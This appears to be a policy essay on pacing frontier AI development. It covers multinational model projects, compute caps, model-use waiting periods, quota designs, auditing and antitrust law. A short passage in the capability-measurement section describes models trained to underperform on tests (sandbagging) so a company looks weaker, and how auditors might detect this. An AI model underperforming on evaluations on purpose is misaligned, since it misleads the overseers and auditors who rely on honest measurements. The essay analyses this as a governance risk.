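*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposes adding a competitor. Countries with substantial AI resources, but not enough to reach the frontier alone, would build models together. Abecassis and colleagues compare the project to Airbus and to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and argue that without it these countries must either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind economically and militarily.

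The proposed members have plenty of researchers but little compute. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. This figure overstates how many a new project could hire, because it includes people born in Europe who have built their careers at American companies. Citation counts also reflect older academic work more than experience with today's largest models.

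In October 2025, known AI computing clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States held 79,000 H100-equivalents, while those in the United States held 1,079,000, almost 14 times as many. The count must miss many sites, since OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents two months later, but the gap gives an idea of the problem.

Abecassis and colleagues project the price of a single leading training run and a single leading cluster by extending past growth:

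| Projected cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

They acknowledge that staying competitive also takes continuous research and many failed experiments. The cost of this work has grown faster than the table might suggest. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half the projected price of the largest cluster in 2028. At that rate, the European Union's commitments of just over €20 billion would last a little more than half a year.

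Abecassis and colleagues accept that a multinational project would also need American chips. The US government could therefore restrict the project, even though its main purpose is to reduce dependence on the United States.

Using open-weight models would be much cheaper, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that licences can forbid military use and that governments may stop companies from publishing more dangerous models. These are good reasons for a country to want its own project as insurance, even if that project never reaches the frontier.

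### Public compute as a floor

Europe has begun to build public computing capacity that could support such a project. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors. As of November 2025, the European Union also planned five "gigafactories" by 2027, each a large AI data centre with at least 100,000 specialised chips.

If each chip counts as one H100, Jupiter has about 1.4% as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and the five gigafactories together would have 29%. But OpenAI's fleet is growing, and if it triples each year, it will reach about 15.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The gigafactories would then have 3% as much, or 10% if each of their chips is as powerful as three H100s.

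That is enough to train a large model. On the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's chips, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. Most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer operations than that. A public programme could therefore keep universities and smaller companies able to train serious models, provided it gave one team at a time enough chips instead of dividing them among hundreds of teams.

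A public project with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would not reach parity. By the export-control formula, it would be about 13 months behind. If OpenAI kept using half its compute to serve customers and the project used all of its own for research, the lag would still be about nine months. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by less than that. For comparison, the NFL sets its minimum team payroll at 90% of the maximum.

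A small entrant would probably do little to increase racing, because the leaders would have no reason to fear it. It would also have little power to make them more careful. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* are based, reports that a government-backed project that put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. But Gan's results suggest that one careful lab has a limited effect even when it is a full competitor. If one of three labs slowed its research to the pace of a lab with no competitors, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 57%.

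## Proposals to limit and allocate research compute

The most detailed plans for limiting AI developers' research aim to slow the development of more capable AI across the whole industry, which their supporters call pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing. The plans do not aim to make developers equal, but each would affect the gaps between them.

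### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out several options for limiting research compute. The simplest would make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would stop them from training better models. A milder version would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so this version would cut its compute for improving capabilities by roughly nine-tenths.

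Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so the plan would require a company to publish the code and results of nearly everything it ran on the safety share. The company could still use those chips to improve its models, but it would pay for all the work and its rivals would get the results for free. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of 5% and raise it once the system worked.

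The publication rule would help developers that are behind because the largest developers would contribute the most, as in revenue sharing in sport. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, OpenAI would have to publish the results of research done on about 436,000 H100-equivalents, SpaceXAI would have to publish results from 154,000, and each could use the other's results.

The 70% minimum would have the opposite effect. A developer could use only one chip for capability research for every 14 that served customers, so a company with good ideas but few customers could not make full use of its chips. European football's spending limits similarly hold back clubs with low revenue. A uniform share also overrides companies' own choices. If Anthropic had used 60% of its compute for research, OpenAI would have had only 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic. If both had used the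 same percentage, OpenAI would have had almost 1.5 times as much.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler rule that would cap capability research at 15% of compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

### Delaying the use of new models

Under the nine-month rule, another of the AI Futures Project's options, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a shorter delay as one of five principles for American legislation. A company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

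Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has adopted a 14-day version. This version exempts safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure.

Waiting periods would delay AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is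 only slightly worse. The two analyses agree partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

How a waiting period affects companies' relative positions depends on which models trigger it. Suppose one company finishes a new model on day 0 and its rival finishes an equally good one on day 100. Without a waiting period, the first company has the better research assistant for 100 days. If both must wait 90 days before using their models, they start using them on days 90 and 190, and the advantage still lasts 100 days.

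If the wait applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, as in Anthropic's 14-day version, the rival does not have to wait. Its model only matches the frontier, so the rival can use it on day 100, and the leader's advantage shrinks to 10 days. A law meant to support parity should therefore compare a new model with the industry's best, not with the same company's previous model.

A long wait could also make companies release models before using them for their own research. Rivals could then study and distil a model while its developer was still waiting to use it, which would weaken the leader's feedback loop. That loop already matters, since The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

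elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, discuss a stricter alternative, under which no company may use a model above a fixed capability level for AI research. Every developer that had reached that level could then use equally capable assistants. They slightly prefer compute caps overall, but think the best policy would combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a limit on the models that assist it.

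A company that delays training alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic may lose less ground than that suggests. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

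### Proportional, equal and sliding limits

Rules that allow the same total research compute can divide it very differently among developers. The table applies three designs to Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025. Each allows the five developers a combined 306,000 or so H100-equivalents for capability research. Under the sliding scale, the developer with the most compute may use 70% of a common baseline, and the limit rises to 110% for the developer with the least. A baseline of about 68,000 H100-equivalents gives the same total as the other two designs.

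| Developer | 5% of its own compute | Equal cap | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87,000 | 61,000 | 48,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 79,000 | 61,000 | 54,000 |
| Anthropic | 60,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 |
| Meta | 50,000 | 61,000 | 68,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 31,000 | 61,000 | 75,000 |
| SpaceXAI's allowance divided by OpenAI's | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.57 |

The proportional limit leaves OpenAI with 2.8 times as much research compute as SpaceXAI, the same ratio as before. The equal cap removes that advantage, and the sliding scale gives SpaceXAI more research compute than OpenAI. SpaceXAI would have to use 12% of its chips for research to reach its allowance under the sliding scale, so lawmakers could not combine this scale with minimums that reserve 95% of chips for purposes other than research.

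The growth of compute gives a rough way to convert these ratios into time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the time it takes to grow 1.57-fold is:

log(1.57) / log(4) ≈ 0.33 years, or about four months

By the same conversion, the 2.8-fold advantage that an equal cap removes is worth about nine months. Making the allowances equal therefore helps the fifth developer more than tilting them in its favour. The runner-up would gain little from the tilt, since 80% of the baseline instead of 70% is worth just over a month.

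These figures assume that:

- every developer uses its whole allowance and learns equally from each unit of compute
- capability depends only on research compute
- allowances keep growing fourfold a year under the rule
- the developers' ranks don't change.

A developer that moved up would lose part of its allowance, so the four months are not a permanent gain.

### If algorithms matter more than compute

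Improvements in methods shorten the lead that extra compute provides. If compute quadruples each year and efficiency doubles every eight months, the 1.57-fold advantage amounts to a lead of just over two months, compared with four months without the efficiency gains. If the quotas were fixed numbers of chips, research compute would stop growing, and the same advantage would amount to about five months with efficiency still doubling every eight months, because all developers would progress more slowly.

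Quotas also do not change a company's know-how. Under the sliding scale, the fifth developer gains on the leader only if it learns more than 64% (70/110) as much as the leader does from each unit of compute. A leader with better researchers and secret methods could stay ahead despite its smaller quota, as Formula One's best teams sometimes have with their smaller testing allowances.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. The analysis suggests that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. If so, caps would also do less to equalise innovation among developers.

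This conflicts with the forecast that a 15% cap would delay rapid self-improvement by a year. The two may differ because people developed the methods in Barnett's list, whereas AI systems that do research need chips to run, so a cap would also limit their number. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more resource-intensive innovations doubled each year. Compute quotas may therefore have more effect in the future than the historical evidence suggests, but nobody has tested them.

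### Measuring capability

A sliding scale based on capability needs an official ranking, and companies would have a reason to look weak. Falling from first to fifth would give a company 57% more research compute. A company could hide its best model or train it to underperform on tests, a practice called sandbagging.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They could train a model further on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use other AI systems to search the company's records for signs of sandbagging. Both methods require access to unreleased models.

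Even if nobody manipulates the scores, they might not rank developers reliably, because the top developers' scores often differ by less than the margin of error. A small measurement error could move a company up one rank and reduce its compute allocation by a tenth of the baseline.

Ranking developers by total compute would avoid this problem, because chips are easier to count than abilities. But it would treat a company with a leading model and relatively few chips, such as Anthropic in early 2026, as a follower. It would also penalise a company for buying chips to serve customers. An equal cap needs no ranking, which is a strong practical argument for it.

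### Auditing and evasion

Auditors would need to know how each developer used its chips. The website for the 15% plan, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), proposes that companies log every computing job with details such as the user, the type and number of chips, the hours, the model and the data. An independent auditor would check these records before companies published totals for each type of use.

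Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined company could cheat their basic method, but they argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it is a serious weakness for small quotas, because OpenAI could hide about 105,000 H100-equivalents, more than its whole 5% allowance. If only OpenAI cheated on that scale under the equal cap of 61,000, it would have 2.7 times as much research compute as SpaceXAI, almost the advantage it had before the cap.

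Waiting periods have the same weakness. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research requires verified accounts of compute, because a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. To enforce a waiting period, auditors must also judge whether a given use of a model counts as AI research. Anthropic has already given METR's evaluators employee-like access, which Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company. That access would help auditors question staff and spot missing records, but it would not automatically reveal chips rented through another company.

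Developers could also use outside companies to evade the rules. A developer could serve a friendly customer, let it generate training data, and buy that data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. The Clippers case suggests that investigators would also need powers over the outside company.

Developers already rent computing power to one another, and a percentage limit would let them trade research capacity along with it. A developer that rented another 300,000 H100-equivalents under a 5% limit could use 15,000 more for research. Under an equal or sliding quota, companies could keep trading chips as long as they could not transfer their research allowances. The rule would have to ban contract research that evades the quota, as Formula One does with testing, because the leaders could otherwise buy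 back the research capacity they had lost.

Equal quotas would also give a developer a reason to set up a second company and collect a second quota. Companies with the same owner would therefore need to share one quota. That rule could penalise a merger between two weak developers, since they would go from two quotas to one.

### An authority that lasts

A quota would have little effect if companies expected the next government to drop it, as the Trump administration dropped the worldwide cap on compute exports. The AI Futures Project thinks an agency that could compel audits might require an act of Congress.

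CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is one candidate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to strengthen CAISI and have it measure how far AI is improving itself. But such a body is exposed to political change. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a different mission after a change of government.

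Congress could write exact quotas into law, but they would soon be out of date. An agency with discretion could keep them current, but a hostile government could also use that discretion to loosen the limits or favour a company. As a compromise, the law could fix the ratios between companies' allowances and let the agency set only the baseline. A new government could then change the pace of the industry but not any company's share.

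The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for simple compute limits. Its preferred long-term system would instead have independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, with that risk capped at perhaps 1% a month. That would let a careful developer move faster than a reckless one. It would also make bias harder to prove, because each decision would rest on an assessor's judgement. A sliding scale would have some of this weakness too, since somebody must decide the ranking.

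### Why companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes a private version of these quotas very risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, which means they condemn these agreements without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

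*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four versions of a plan to pause development when a model fails a safety test.

| Arrangement | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk that a court condemns it as a restriction on output |
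| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires developers to pause | Lawful |

An agreement to divide research compute would resemble the contract in the second row. It might look even worse to a court, because it would give each competitor a quota, as a cartel does.

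Antitrust law treats sports leagues more leniently partly because their product would not exist without cooperation. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), on that ground. AI developers can make their products without cooperating, and the labour exemption does not cover chips.

Safety is also a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case may rule out weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Most of the experts this business group consulted opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what cooperation they would allow.

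Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately.

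The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's response, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. The companies would not need an exemption if a law imposed the compute limits directly.

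### Would the limits entrench the leaders?

Critics see such requests as attempts at regulatory capture, with companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the proposed exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) support using compute as a tool of regulation but warn that badly designed rules could centralise power.

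Whether a limit on research compute protects the leaders depends on its design. A percentage limit does, because it preserves their advantage in chips and slows any rival trying to catch up through research. An equal cap removes that advantage, so a leader seeking protection would have little reason to support one. Amodei's principles would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which spares newcomers the cost of compliance. A newcomer would still face the limits once it became a serious competitor, and a percentage limit could then keep it from advancing further because it would have few chips.

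### The cost in speed and innovation

Foreign competition is a harder problem, because a quota in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's more important advantage is compute, of which it has about nine times as much as China.

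A strict quota would leave much of that advantage unused. A 5% limit would leave the five American companies 306,000 H100-equivalents for research. Chinese developers would have more than three times as many if they could use half of their country's roughly 2 million for research. If China came close, the United States could return its chips to research, but only if the government noticed in time and was willing to act.

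A looser cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents would also give the five developers equal allowances, and SpaceXAI could reach it with about half of its chips. OpenAI's research compute would still fall by about two-thirds. By the formula used for export controls, this would delay OpenAI by about six months, which is comparable to the whole American lead. Chinese developers would also slow somewhat, because they would have less to copy. Equalising American developers without slowing the leaders would require giving the others more chips.

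Slower research would also delay benefits. The think tank IFP lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible losses. It proposes restricting automated AI research only after that research passes a threshold for severe risk, then moving the resources into wider use of existing AI or other specified work. The 70% minimum would also shift compute toward the use of existing AI. OpenAI's customers, for example, would get about 40% more of its compute than in 2025. That could speed up medical and scientific work that today's models can already do, but it would not replace discoveries that need a better model.

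Commentators also disagree about how long the delay should last. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how a government would enforce it, so supporters and opponents often argue about different policies.
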